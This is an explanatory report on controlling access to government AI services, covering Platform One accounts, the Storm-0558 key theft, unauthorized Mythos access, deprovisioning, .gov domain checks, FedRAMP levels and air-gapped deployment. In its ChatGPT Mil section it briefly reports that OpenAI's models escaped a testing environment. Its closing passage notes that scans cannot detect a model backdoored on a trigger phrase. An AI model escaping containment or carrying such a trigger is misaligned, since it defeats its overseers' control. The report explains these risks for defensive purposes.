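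A product must meet these conditions to get priority in the authorization queue, but it can get an ordinary authorization without them. The conditions also bind only the seller, so an agency can buy a product with SCIM, never connect it, and keep removing accounts by hand.

### Getting a Platform One account

Platform One, an Air Force service that hosts software and development tools for the Defense Department, requires a good deal of paperwork in addition to these controls. A programmer on a military AI project might use it to read code, track bugs and chat with colleagues. Anyone with a work email can register an account, which is all they need to download software packages from Platform One's library, Iron Bank.

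Most other tools require membership in a group for a particular impact level (IL), the department's grade for how sensitive a cloud service's data may be. IL2 is for public and other low-sensitivity information, and IL4 is for controlled unclassified information. Platform One's undated guide for new users describes four routes:

| What the applicant has | Who has to sign for her | What she gets |
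|---|---|---|
| A .mil email address | Nobody | IL2 and IL4 |
| A CAC, linked to the account | Nobody | IL2 and IL4 |
| A CAC on order and a one-hour security course | A government sponsor and a security manager | IL4 for 90 days |
| A one-hour security course | A government sponsor | IL2 for 90 days |

The last two routes require DD Form 2875, the department's standard system access request. The applicant fills in her part and emails it to the sponsor, a government official responsible for the work, who signs with a CAC. That signature locks the applicant's answers. For IL4, the form then goes to a security manager, who looks her up in the department's personnel database, confirms that a background investigation exists or is in progress, and signs as well. Platform One's help desk completes the rest. Someone who wants access at both levels has to submit two nearly identical forms.

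An applicant without a card needs one more signature to move from IL2 to IL4, from a security manager who has seen evidence of vetting. The applicant's own signature proves little, because she may create the digital certificate for it herself. The security manager can be her own company's security officer rather than a government employee. The officer only confirms what a government database already contains, so a false answer would be easy to expose despite the apparent conflict of interest.

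IL4 also has stricter network rules. A user who tries to open an IL4 code repository in her browser gets a timeout error unless she has first logged in to App Gate, a program that lets only approved users reach those tools. JETEP's *Platform One Onboarding*, written for users of a Defense Department portal hosted there, shows that this login requires the card and its PIN.

The JETEP portal itself accepts a weaker login. After linking a card once, a user can log in from her own phone or computer with a password and a six-digit code from an app. An attacker could relay that login through a fake page, and NIST does not count typed codes as phishing-resistant. A user can choose the safer method by leaving the password field blank at registration, so that she always needs the card, but the guide presents this mainly as a way to skip a step. JETEP's password rules are also out of date. They require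 two special characters, a capital letter and a number, while NIST's current guidelines forbid such requirements and rely on length and a list of banned passwords.

Membership in the right group doesn't give a user access to every project. An administrator has to admit each user to private code and chat channels, and can't find a user's name in a tool until that user has logged in to it at least once, perhaps because the tool creates the account at the first login.

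### The stolen Microsoft signing key

Under federation, a service accepts any statement signed with the identity provider's signing key. Anyone who holds that key can therefore sign a statement about any user, and the service will accept it even though nobody has logged in.

In 2023, hackers linked to China used forged logins to break into email accounts hosted by Microsoft. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and private experts, published its review of the attack in 2024. The hackers, whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558, had obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign logins for consumer accounts. Because of a flaw in Microsoft's checks, its email service for businesses and governments also accepted logins signed with that key. The hackers read the mail of more than 500 people at 22 organizations. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and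 Nicholas Burns, the U.S. ambassador to China. The hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The victims' smart cards and PINs did not stop the attackers. The mail server accepts a forged statement as proof that the user has already logged in, so it does not require a card.

The board found that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion. Microsoft should have retired the key in 2021, but it had been replacing such keys by hand, stopped after an outage that year, and had no alarm for old keys still in use. Microsoft has never established how the hackers got the key. The State Department discovered the intrusion in mid-June 2023, about a month after it began. It caught the intrusion because its analysts had written their own alert for unusual access and it paid for a license with detailed mail logs, which the cheaper license did not include.

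An AI service that relies on federation has the same weakness. With a forged statement, an intruder could open a user's chat history and uploaded files and search any document collections her groups can reach. Keeping signing keys in tamper-resistant hardware makes them harder to steal, and replacing them often limits how long a stolen key works. At the highest of NIST's three federation levels, the user also has to prove directly to the service that she holds her card or another authenticator. If the service has its own record of that authenticator, a forged statement is not enough to get in. However, each service then has to do some of the card checking that federation was supposed to spare it.

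### Outsiders and the Mythos model

In a more recent case, the intruders apparently didn't have to forge anything. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations because the model was skilled at hacking. On April 21, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it and had used it regularly since.

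Bloomberg relied on an unnamed person and documents, and SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that screenshots and a live demonstration backed up the account. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through an outside vendor's systems, and said it had no indication that its own systems were affected. The demonstration is good evidence that the group was using the model, but the explanation of how they got in is less certain.

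According to that explanation, one member of the forum worked for an Anthropic contractor and had real credentials. The group then guessed where the model was located. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites Bloomberg's report that the group based its guess on knowledge of Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training startup.

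If this is right, a smart card would not have helped much, because the contractor could have logged in with one too. The failure was in authorization, since the contractor's account could reach a model it was not supposed to use, and the only protection was that the model's address was secret. A server that checked every request against a list of accounts approved for Mythos would have refused the group's requests even if Anthropic had published the address.

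David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that the leak "was bound to happen." About 40 companies had access, which he thought meant thousands of people, and a leak does become more likely as more people have access. He also said that if a random Discord group could get in, China already had. China's intelligence services surely had the motive and the skill, but Lindner offered no evidence that they had gotten in.

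The group reportedly was able to use the model but did not obtain its weights, so Anthropic could still cut off its access once it knew which account to close.

### How long access outlasts a job

When someone leaves an agency, her access to an AI service can continue for as long as this sum allows:

exposure = reporting delay + synchronization delay + remaining session life

The reporting delay runs from her departure until somebody tells the people who run the identity provider. The synchronization delay is the time before the AI service learns of the change. The remaining session life is how long she can keep working in a browser window that is already logged in, because many services check a user's identity only at login. Suppose her manager files the notice after 3 days, the service updates its accounts every 24 hours and a session lasts 8 hours. Then

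exposure = 3 days + 24 hours + 8 hours = 4 days 8 hours

The 104-hour total is the worst case, in which she logs in just before the service closes her account. An agency should fix the manager's delay first, because it makes up 72 of those hours. Notice on the day of departure would save nearly 3 days without bothering other employees. For a planned departure, the agency knows the date in advance and can schedule the cutoff, so the reporting delay can be zero. Cutting sessions from 8 hours to 1 would save only 7 hours and annoy every employee several times a day. The top level of NIST's scale allows sessions of up to 12 hours.

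On a large platform, a delay of a few days in removing each account can leave many accounts open. If a tenth of GenAI.mil's 1.7 million users left the department each year, about 466 would leave every day. If each kept access for 4 days 8 hours after leaving, roughly 2,000 departed people would have working access at any time. The turnover rate and the delays are invented for this example, and the platform's card and network requirements would stop many of those people. A service that people can open from home with a password would lack those protections.

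Taking back a person's card doesn't always end their access. The PIV standard requires the issuer to revoke a canceled card's login certificates only if it can't collect and destroy the card. This rule is reasonable for the card itself, since the private key exists nowhere else, but destroying the card doesn't close a session that is already open or block an account that also accepts a password. Revocation also depends on someone at the agency telling the issuer that a certificate should be revoked.

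The last term in the formula has no limit if the person holds an API key without an expiry date. An API key is a long secret string that a program uses to send requests to an AI service. A departing engineer can take a copy with her, and it will work without a card, a PIN or signing in through the identity provider. Agencies also have a reason to leave such keys active, because a program she wrote may still use the key every night, and cancelling it may break something that nobody else understands. If the key has an expiry date, someone has to find out who needs it while the engineer is still around to ask.

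Expiry dates also limit how long people keep access after they leave. Platform One's accounts last 90 days, so if a contractor leaves on day 10 and nobody reports it, her access still ends 80 days later. Platform One is more lenient with users locked out of its code and project-tracking tools. They must name someone who can confirm that their project still has funding, and the help desk restores their access temporarily while it checks. This keeps a paperwork error from stopping a team's work, but it also lets people back in whose project has ended. Restoring access only after the check would be safer, and for a tool that holds controlled information, that is probably worth a day's lost work.

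Transfers are harder to detect than departures. An employee who moves to another office keeps her card and email address and stays in the personnel database, so nothing prompts the identity provider to close her account. Unless someone removes her from her old groups, she keeps her existing access and gains more with each move. An AI service that searches every document its user may read would then search the files of all her former offices.

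The Interior Department's inspector general reported in 2023 that the department had failed to disable inactive accounts promptly or to enforce its limits on password age, which left more than 6,000 accounts open to attack. Inactive accounts attract intruders because their owners aren't there to notice strange activity.

In February 2024, the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency described an intrusion at an unnamed state government organization. The attacker had logged in to the organization's private network with a former employee's administrator account, whose password had probably leaked in an earlier breach. The attacker then apparently found the password of a second administrator account, with even broader privileges, on a server that the first account could reach. Neither account required a second factor. Requiring a smart card, or removing the former employee's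 account promptly, would have stopped the first login.

Even a delay of minutes can be too long when the person leaving is angry. In December 2025, federal prosecutors charged two brothers who had worked for a company that hosted data for many federal agencies. The company had fired them both during a video call that February. According to the indictment, one brother tried to log in minutes later and found his account closed, but the other brother still had access and deleted about 96 databases of government information within roughly an hour. The company knew about the firings in advance, so late reporting was not the cause. It should have closed every account before the call began, which required a complete list of them.

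## Limiting access to .gov and .mil accounts

A company that runs an AI service for the government rarely has a complete list of who should be able to log in, but it can use a domain allowlist instead. The shortest useful allowlist contains only .gov, which covers American governments at every level, and .mil, which covers the armed forces.

### Three ways to check a domain

The weakest check covers only the ending of the email address a user types. This proves nothing about the user, since anyone can type somebody else's address, but it can be good enough when a false address would gain someone little, such as a page without ads. For example, GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, has special terms for federal users. It promises not to show other companies' ads on pages with government content if the account's email address ends in .gov, .mil or .fed.us, an older federal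 ending.

Checking only the last few letters of an email address can admit the wrong people. A programmer who wants to admit the Department of Veterans Affairs might accept every address that ends in "va.gov", but that would also admit staff of the city of Alexandria, Virginia, which uses alexandriava.gov. Similar collisions are likely, because the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which runs .gov, wants many local bodies to include their state in the name. CISA gives WallaWallaWA.gov and BooneCSDIA.gov as examples. The program has to compare whole names between the dots. Searching for ".gov" anywhere in the address is worse, because it would also admit British officials, whose addresses end in .gov.uk.

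A better check is to send a link or code to the address and wait for a response. This proves that whoever responded could read the mailbox's mail at that moment. GitHub uses this check for a semi-private group where government employees trade advice about software, which people can join once GitHub has verified the government email on their account.

An emailed confirmation link does not identify the person who opens it. Several people may read a shared mailbox, and some security software opens every link in incoming messages to check for malware, which can confirm an address before anyone reads the message. Requiring the user to copy a code from the message prevents this automatic confirmation. The bigger weakness is that many services never recheck an address after confirming it.

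Some federal websites combine the mailbox check with Login.gov, the government's shared login service. Any member of the public can use Login.gov (GSA, 2026, privacy assessment), so these sites rely on the email domain to show that an account holder works for the government. GSA's *U.S. Digital Registry for Federal Agencies*, which lists official social media accounts and apps, requires federal employees and contractors to have a .gov or .mil address on their Login.gov account. The government's website search service asks for an official government email, which it expects to be .gov or .mil "in most cases" (*How to create an account and sign in*).

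People can keep using a Login.gov account after they leave a federal job. The federal hiring system USA Staffing lets users add a federal address to a Login.gov account that already has a personal one. A help page, *Try not to use a .gov, .mil or .edu email address*, advises against depending on a work address because people lose access to the mailbox when they leave. But if a former employee signs in with her personal address, the old .gov address may still be on her account, and a website that accepts it without checking it again would let her in. FedCenter, an environmental compliance site for federal agencies, disables accounts after 90 days of inactivity, but this doesn't stop a former employee who keeps logging in.

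The strongest check accepts only logins through the agency's own identity provider. The user enters her email address, and the service uses its domain to choose which agency's login page to open. A stranger who enters a State Department address reaches the State Department's login page but cannot log in. The agency also verifies the user at each new login, so she cannot log in again once it closes her account.

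### How USAi admits people

USAi, GSA's shared AI site, has stricter access rules than a .gov account requirement. Users who open it from an ordinary connection get a message from GSA that the site did not recognize their network location and that USAi works only from an approved government network within a participating agency. GSA's *USAi Trial Privacy Policy* describes the users as partner agencies, their employees, and contractors with authorized network access.

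An agency has to join before its staff can use the site. GSA invited every federal agency to request access by email when it launched the site. A city clerk with a .gov address could not use it, because her city is not a partner and her office is not on a partner's network.

The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, is one agency that has joined USAi. According to FHFA's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026), its employees and contractors sign in with their FHFA credentials through the agency's own login system, which sends USAi each user's name, email address and login name. The system apparently doesn't send users' citizenship or whether they are employees or contractors, so USAi could not apply a rule that depended on either. FHFA would have to enforce such a rule itself before letting users through.

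GSA both runs and uses USAi, and it sends slightly more information about its users. Its June privacy assessment lists each user's organization and role as well as name and address (GSA, 2026). A supervisor assigns the role, and every user needs a second factor to log in.

An agency can leave as easily as it joins. Under FHFA's agreement, GSA was to delete the agency's user accounts and raw usage logs within 30 days of the agreement's end, or by July 2026 at the latest. An outside service with a separate password for each person would have to find those accounts one at a time.

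### Who holds a .gov address

Hurricane Electric's *gov TLD Report* (2026), from a company that operates internet networks, counted 16,307 .gov domains on July 18, 2026. Few of them are federal. *Assessing Resilience in Authoritative DNS Infrastructure Supporting Government Services* (2025) examined the registry's federal list in November 2025 and found 1,308 separate domains. The counts are eight months apart, but together they give a rough federal share:

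1,308 / 16,307 ≈ 8%

18F (2014), a team of technologists inside GSA, reported just over 5,300 .gov domains in December 2014, of which about 1,300, or a quarter, were federal. The number of federal domains has hardly changed since, while the number of other domains has grown from about 4,000 to about 15,000. A service that has admitted every .gov address since 2014 now admits three times as many domains.

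CISA's *Data* page offers a daily list of every domain, sorted into federal, interstate, state or territory, tribal, county, city, special district and school district, though it gives no totals. Route Fifty's *States, localities should transition to the .gov domain ‘hard stop’* (2023) worked out a breakdown from federal data in November 2023:

| Type of organization | Number using .gov |
|---|---|
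| Cities and their agencies | more than 4,700 |
| States and their agencies | more than 1,200 |
| Federal bodies | more than 1,100 |
| Counties, tribes, regional bodies and others | about 2,600 (the remainder) |
| Total | more than 9,600 |

The local part of .gov will probably keep growing. A .gov domain is free, and state, local and tribal governments need one to receive certain federal cybersecurity grants, according to CISA. In *gov registrar* (2026), a notice about the application form, CISA expects 3,000 nonfederal applicants a year, each spending about 20 minutes on it. Cameron Dixon, who manages the registry, told FedTech (2023) that "mosquito districts and road districts" are eligible. A copy of the .gov domain list on Hugging Face includes the Star Meadows Fire District in Montana. An AI service that accepts any .gov account would also be open to that fire district.

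The federal share of .gov mailboxes is surely higher than the 8 percent federal share of .gov domains, because some federal domains serve far more people than local ones. The Department of Veterans Affairs has hundreds of thousands of employees under va.gov, while a small town may have three under its domain. Nobody seems to publish the federal share of mailboxes.

Many people with federal email addresses aren't federal employees. Scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory have lanl.gov addresses, but they work for Triad National Security, the company that runs the laboratory for the Energy Department. Defense contractors often have .mil addresses. The Defense Department usually puts a tag such as "ctr", for contractor, before the @ sign, but a filter that checks only for .mil will miss it. The Coast Guard uses uscg.mil although it belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, so a service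 meant only for the Defense Department can't rely on .mil either.

Other people do government work without a government address. Staff at SLAC, another Energy Department laboratory, use Stanford University addresses. GSA's list *Government Domains Outside .Gov and .Mil* includes the Federal Reserve banks. The list had 9,200 websites when *Algorithmic Misjudgement in Google Search Results* (2024) used it to identify government sites, almost as many as the .gov domains on CISA's list at the time. Most of these sites probably belong to local governments. *Hundreds of Wisconsin jurisdictions not using cybersecurity best practices* (Shur, 2026) reported that small jurisdictions with limited resources struggle to switch to .gov, even under pressure from election security officials.

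A town may also have a .gov website while its staff still use their old email addresses. In the Hugging Face copy, the city of Kalispell, Montana, lists a .com address as the security contact for its .gov domain, and the town of Dutton lists a Gmail address. Employees in such places could fail a check for a .gov email address even though their government has a .gov domain.

Some countries would need a much shorter list of approved domains than others. *Assessing Resilience in Authoritative DNS Infrastructure Supporting Government Services* found that all 41 public services on Brazil's national list ran under two parent domains, while the British list had 5,475. These are website domains, and staff email may follow a different pattern. Agencies that share a few domains are easier to admit as a group but harder to tell apart.

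### Nine applicants

Suppose that an AI service has this policy: admit US citizens who currently work for a federal agency or the armed forces, as employees or under contract, and nobody else. Nine people apply. All of them are invented, and so are these details:

- The city clerk has a .gov address from her city.
- The laboratory scientist has a .gov address, but her laboratory runs its own identity provider, which the service has not connected.
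- The departed employee's agency closed her mailbox and login on her last day.
- The thief can read a federal employee's mail but doesn't have the smart card that the agency's login requires.

The first form of the rule accepts anyone who types an email address ending in .gov or .mil. The second also emails a link to that address, and the third requires a login from a connected federal agency.

| Applicant | Policy | Address ending | Mailbox link | Agency login |
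|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal employee | Admit | Admitted | Admitted | Admitted |
| City clerk | Refuse | Admitted (wrong) | Admitted (wrong) | Refused |
| Service member | Admit | Admitted | Admitted | Admitted |
| Contractor with an agency account | Admit | Admitted | Admitted | Admitted |
| Contractor with a company address | Admit | Refused (wrong) | Refused (wrong) | Refused (wrong) |
| Laboratory scientist | Admit | Admitted | Admitted | Refused (wrong) |
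| Foreign-national employee | Refuse | Admitted (wrong) | Admitted (wrong) | Admitted (wrong) |
| Departed employee | Refuse | Admitted (wrong) | Refused | Refused |
| Thief with a stolen mailbox | Refuse | Admitted (wrong) | Admitted (wrong) | Refused |
| **Wrong admissions** | | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| **Wrong refusals** | | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The table makes the first form look better than it is, because a tenth applicant with no connection to any government could also type a .gov address and get access.

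The choice between the mailbox link and the agency login depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let a wrong admission cost *w* times as much as a wrong refusal. The link then costs 3*w* + 1 and the agency login costs *w* + 2, so the link is better only if

3*w* + 1 < *w* + 2, or *w* < 1/2

In other words, turning away an eligible person would have to be more than twice as bad as letting in an ineligible one. That might be true for a discussion group, but it is very unlikely for a service that holds contracts and personnel files.

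The service can easily improve the mailbox link by replacing ".gov" with CISA's list of federal domains. The clerk then fails the check, and the scientist still gets in if her laboratory's domain is on the list. The link's weighted error total is now 2*w* + 1, and the two methods have equal totals when the mistakes are equally bad.

Every version of the rule admits the foreign-national employee, because her address, mailbox and login are all genuine. To apply the citizenship condition, her agency would have to include citizenship in its signed statement or keep her out of the group that can use the service. Agency login also wrongly refuses two people. To fix this, the service could connect the laboratory's identity provider, and an agency could sponsor an account for the contractor. The counts can't be used to estimate error rates, because a real population would have far more ordinary employees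 than this one, but they do show where an administrator still needs to act.

### Stolen mailboxes, a false town and misread addresses

Criminals sell stolen government email accounts. In November 2024, the FBI warned American companies about a seller who had advertised "High Quality .gov emails" on a criminal forum that August and claimed to have government addresses from more than 25 countries. Buyers often want these accounts to send fake emergency data requests. Police can ask a technology company for a customer's details without a court order when a life is in danger, and an official address makes a fake request look real.

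Abnormal AI, a company that sells email security, reported in August 2025 that active police and government accounts were on sale for as little as $40. The company benefits from alarm about hijacked mailboxes, but its report is consistent with the FBI's. The cheapest accounts probably come from small offices with weak passwords, and a mailbox at a particular federal agency would presumably cost more. But a service that admits all .gov accounts would accept either one.

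At least one person has used a stolen government email account to seek access to an AI company's product. Federal prosecutors said in 2023 that an American man had taken over a Bangladeshi police official's email account and used it to get a subscriber's personal details from a social media platform. He also used it to try to buy a license from a facial recognition company that did not sell to the general public.

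An attacker can also obtain a whole domain. In November 2019, the security journalist Brian Krebs reported that a man had registered exeterri.gov by impersonating the mayor of Exeter, Rhode Island. The man had copied letterhead from the town's website and used a free Gmail address and an internet phone number. A fraudulently obtained domain is more useful than a stolen mailbox because its holder can create unlimited addresses that would pass a mailbox check. The holder could also run an identity provider in the town's name, but a service that connects only to agencies it has already dealt with would refuse him.

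In March 2020, GSA, which then ran the registry, began requiring a notarized signature on each application. Congress later moved the registry to CISA. CISA now verifies the identity of everyone who requests a domain and checks that the organization qualifies, according to the State of Oklahoma's guide for its local governments. Registrar accounts also require a second factor, according to Route Fifty. These changes make Krebs's case much harder to repeat, but they protect only the registration. CISA does not check who later receives a mailbox from a town.

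A service can also misread an address. Email standards are old and allow unusual address formats that programs interpret differently. Gareth Heyes, a researcher at the security company PortSwigger, showed in *Splitting the Email Atom* (2024) that one program could treat an address as belonging to an approved domain while the mail program delivered the confirmation message elsewhere. An attacker who received that message could use its link to verify an address at an organization where he had no mailbox. Heyes found the problem in several widely used products, including GitHub, which fixed it.

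The mailbox link is weaker than it appears in the table, because the attack Heyes found doesn't require stealing anything. A service can defend itself by rejecting unusual addresses and making sure that the program that checks the domain and the program that sends the mail interpret each address the same way. Requiring an agency login is safer still, because a misread address would only send the attacker to an agency's login page.

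### One switch, one point of failure

Despite these failures, a domain rule is worth having. A small team can set one up in an afternoon, and even the mailbox version keeps out nearly everyone who has no government mailbox and isn't willing to steal one. The rule also lets the service cut off a whole organization at once. If criminals take over a town's email system, the service can remove the town from its list and block every account there, including any it didn't know about.

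The same arrangement concentrates risk in the agency's identity provider, as the 2023 Microsoft intrusion showed. An outage at the provider also locks staff out of every connected service.

Whoever controls the .gov registry can change where mail for any .gov domain goes, and so could collect the confirmation links sent to those addresses. In 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, questioned whether CISA should eventually be the sole manager of .gov, according to Route Fifty. The center expected central management to save money and improve accountability, but also to create a single point of failure. For access control, one well-defended registry still seems better than thousands of towns buying names from commercial sellers with whatever security each offers.

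The rule can shut out the people an agency most needs. A university researcher studying how a benefits chatbot treats applicants has a .edu address. Staff of Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, have addresses ending in .gov.uk. Independent testers mostly have company or personal addresses.

A 2020 CISA directive requires civilian agencies to let the public look for flaws in their internet-facing systems, and bars them from limiting this to US citizens or people they have vetted. But if an AI service is limited to .gov and .mil accounts, an outsider can examine the login page but can't find out whether the model behind it reveals other people's documents. To check that, the agency has to give outside testers access.

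A guest account in the agency's own identity provider is usually the best way to admit an outside tester who has no .gov or .mil account. A named employee sponsors the guest, the account has an expiry date, and the guest uses the same strong login as everyone else. Adding the tester's whole university to the allowlist would take less effort, but it would also admit tens of thousands of students.

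### Personal AI accounts

A domain rule controls access only to the service that applies it. Staff who don't qualify, or who don't like the approved tool, can still open a personal account with an AI company in a minute or two.

Some governments have measured how many of their employees use public chatbots. In 2024, the information commissioner of the Australian state of Victoria investigated a child protection worker who had used ChatGPT to help write a court report. Nearly 900 employees of the worker's department, almost 13 percent of its workforce, had visited the ChatGPT website in the second half of 2023. The figure includes people who looked once and left, and it misses anyone who used ChatGPT only on a phone at home. The commissioner ordered the department to block ChatGPT and similar sites.

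Jonathan Bright and colleagues at Britain's Alan Turing Institute surveyed 938 people who worked in health, education, social work and emergency services for *Generative AI is already widespread in the public sector* (2024). They found that 22 percent used a generative AI system, while only 32 percent felt that their workplace had clear guidance. The survey didn't establish whose accounts they used.

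Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* did look at accounts, though across organizations of many kinds, not just governments. About 15 percent of employees regularly used generative AI on their work devices. Of those, 72 percent had accounts under non-work email addresses, and another 17 percent used a work address without going through their employer's login system. Employers could therefore directly close the AI accounts of only about one user in nine. All these surveys predate the large government platforms. Unapproved use has probably fallen where staff now have a decent official tool, but little public data exists to confirm it.

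An employee who signs up for a public chatbot with her .gov address is easy to mistake for an official user, and the AI company may even have verified that the address is hers. But the account is her own, with her own password, and her agency can't see it. If the company never checks the address again, she can leave the agency and still have the account and everything she typed into it.

In the best-known recent case, Madhu Gottumukkala, then the acting director of CISA, uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT in the summer of 2025, according to a January 2026 Politico report. The documents were unclassified but marked "for official use only," and the uploads set off automated security warnings. Most employees of the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent, could not open ChatGPT at work. Gottumukkala had permission because he had asked for an exception soon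 after he arrived.

CISA replied that Gottumukkala had permission to use ChatGPT "with DHS controls in place" and that the use was "short-term and limited." The agency said he last used it in mid-July 2025, under a temporary exception that some other employees also had, and that ChatGPT was still blocked by default. Politico's sources dated some of the warnings to August, which is hard to reconcile with CISA's date. Either way, the block worked as designed, and the documents got out because of the exception. The department had its own chatbot, which kept information on federal networks, so a narrower exception could have covered only the features that the official tool lacked.

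Agencies can also apply the domain rule in reverse, to outgoing traffic. Google and Microsoft let an organization's network add a header to each login request listing the accounts the organization allows. An employee on that network can then log in to her agency account but not her personal one. Unlike blocking the whole website, this keeps the approved version available. It has no effect on her phone, so it works best when the approved version is good enough that she doesn't use her phone instead.

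### When the domain is enough

To decide how far to trust a domain, a service can consider the least suitable person who would pass the check. If the rule admits every confirmed .gov mailbox, that person might be a mosquito control district employee with no federal business, or a criminal who bought access to a mailbox for $40. If neither could do much harm, the rule is sufficient by itself. GitHub's discussion group probably meets this test, and so would a training course on writing good prompts, or a demonstration chatbot that stores nothing and cannot access government files.

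Once a service keeps chat histories or accepts uploaded documents, an account is worth far more than $40 to some buyers. The service should then require the agency's own login and use the email domain only to send users to the right login page. USAi also requires an approved network and an agreement with each agency, which is reasonable for a platform where staff upload case files.

Requiring a .gov or .mil address is only a first filter for systems that search an agency's records or hold its private code. It excludes millions of outsiders, but most people with a valid agency login have no need to see most of the files, so administrators still have to decide whether to admit each user.

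## Government clouds, classified networks and air gaps

The supply clerk who tries to open GenAI.mil at home has the right card and the right job, but her laptop cannot reach the server. Agencies deliberately limit network access in this way for sensitive work. They run a model in a cloud that only certain networks can reach and only certain engineers may maintain, or on a network with no route to the internet. Two grading systems determine which data an agency may put in which cloud.

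### FedRAMP levels and impact levels

FedRAMP grades a cloud service by the harm a breach of its data could do: Low for "limited" harm, Moderate for "serious" harm and High for "severe or catastrophic" harm. Under the traditional process, a company must meet 323 security controls for Moderate and 410 for High. The Defense Department's impact levels (IL) also set rules about the network connection and the people who run the servers. There is no IL1 or IL3 because the department merged them into IL2 and IL4.

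| Grade | Data allowed | Connection | Who may run the servers | AI product in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP Low | Public and other low-risk information | Internet | Staff the company has screened | Federal version of ChatGPT (also covers Moderate) |
| FedRAMP Moderate | Most unclassified work, including CUI | Internet | Staff the company has screened | ChatGPT Enterprise with GPT-5.6 |
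| FedRAMP High | Unclassified data whose loss could be catastrophic, such as emergency service records | Internet, often to a separate government cloud | Screened staff; some cloud companies add a US-person rule | Claude for Government with Fable 5.1 |
| IL2 | Defense information that is public or needs little protection | Internet | Staff with a background check | OpenAI's models in Amazon's government cloud (authorized up to IL5) |
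| IL4 | CUI | The department's unclassified network, through a guarded gateway | US persons with a background investigation; others only under escort | Same as IL2 |
| IL5 | More sensitive CUI and unclassified national security systems | Same as IL4, on hardware separate from nonfederal customers | Same as IL4 | Gemini, ChatGPT Mil and Grok on GenAI.mil |
| IL6, on the Secret network | Classified information up to Secret | SIPRNet, the military's Secret network | US citizens with Secret clearances | AI from eight companies, under agreements of May 2026 |
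| Top Secret networks, informally IL7 | Classified information up to Top Secret | JWICS, the main Top Secret network, and others like it | US citizens with Top Secret clearances | The same eight companies |

Each grade applies to a product running in a particular place, not to a model. The federal version of ChatGPT goes no higher than FedRAMP Moderate on OpenAI's list for government customers. OpenAI's coding tool Codex and its API, which lets other programs use its models, reach FedRAMP High and IL5 when they run in GovCloud, Amazon's separate cloud for government. Anthropic's government platform is at FedRAMP High, and the company's Fable 5.1 model became available there in September 2026, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* (2026).

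FedRAMP Moderate and IL4 both cover CUI, but the Defense Department does not accept a Moderate authorization for its own CUI. An employee at the Department of Health and Human Services can therefore put a contract marked CUI into ChatGPT Enterprise, while a Marine Corps clerk needs a product at IL4 or above to do the same.

Access to classified networks also depends on where the user is. Terminals for Secret networks are in controlled offices, and people read most Top Secret intelligence in guarded rooms where phones are banned. An analyst who wants to ask a model about a Top Secret report has to go to one of those rooms.

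### How ChatGPT reached GenAI.mil

Work on a version of ChatGPT for the military's controlled information began in February 2026. In June, an OpenAI official expected it to go live in "early July." ChatGPT Mil launched on August 31, about eight weeks later than expected, according to Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*.

A defense official told the outlet that CUI could not go into the commercial product, so engineers had to build a separate environment. A former official who had taken part in such tests called the process "arduous." The team has to find computing capacity, keep track of users and their security conditions, compile the data the model will use and anticipate what people will ask. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) builds the environment, and the NSA looks for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out. The second concern was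 realistic, since OpenAI's models escaped a testing environment that July.

Any of these steps could have caused the delay. GPT-5.6 didn't need most of them to reach civilian agencies, because it was added to a service that FedRAMP had already authorized. Later versions of ChatGPT Mil should likewise reach GenAI.mil faster, unless DISA and the NSA repeat all their work each time.

Grok took longer to deploy. The Pentagon had signed an agreement with its maker around the time GenAI.mil opened in December 2025, but Nextgov/FCW still reported no deployment on the morning of August 31. Later that day, Vincent reported that both Grok and ChatGPT had cleared IL5 and gone live.

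ChatGPT Mil launched with chat, files, projects and custom versions of the chatbot, and the department planned to add more features over time. Missing features can matter as much as an old model. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official said that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home could produce as much as four hours on government systems. The official complained that GenAI.mil had no API, could not work inside an email inbox and did not let users build agents.

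Users had already built hundreds of thousands of agents on GenAI.mil, so the official probably meant agents that can act in other systems. The twelvefold difference is one person's estimate for unspecified tasks, but even a much smaller difference would give staff a reason to work at home.

### Getting a model onto a closed network

Strictly speaking, an air-gapped system has no connection to any outside network, so someone has to carry files to it on a disk or another device. Most of the big classified networks do not meet that definition, because cross-domain devices link them to less sensitive networks and control what passes between them. They still have no open route to the internet.

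The simplest such device is a data diode, which sends light down an optical fiber from a transmitter on the unclassified side to a receiver on the classified side. The receiver has no transmitter, so nothing can come back, even if an attacker has taken over the computers at both ends. The receiving computer also cannot request lost pieces of a file, so the sender has to include extra data for reconstructing them or send the file several times.

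Moving information out of a Secret network is harder than moving it in, because it may contain secrets. A device called a guard checks each file against rules about its format, markings and content, and often requires a person to approve the release. Guards work well on short messages in a fixed format but are much worse at judging a model's free-form answer, which can reveal a secret without using any of the words the guard checks for.

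Weights normally have to travel only inward. Suppose that a model has one trillion of them, each taking up one byte, and that the diode carries one billion bits a second. A byte is eight bits, so the transfer takes

8 × 1,000,000,000,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 8,000 seconds

That is about 2.2 hours. Copying therefore accounts for very little of a delay that lasts months.

Before the transfer, the vendor computes a hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file. After the transfer, the agency computes the hash again, compares the two, and scans the package for malicious software. A matching hash shows only that the agency received what the vendor sent, and a scan can't detect from a trillion numbers whether somebody trained the model to misbehave when its input contains a certain phrase. Because neither check can establish that the model is safe to use, the agency has to run it and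 test its behavior, ideally on a separate system, before an official approves it.

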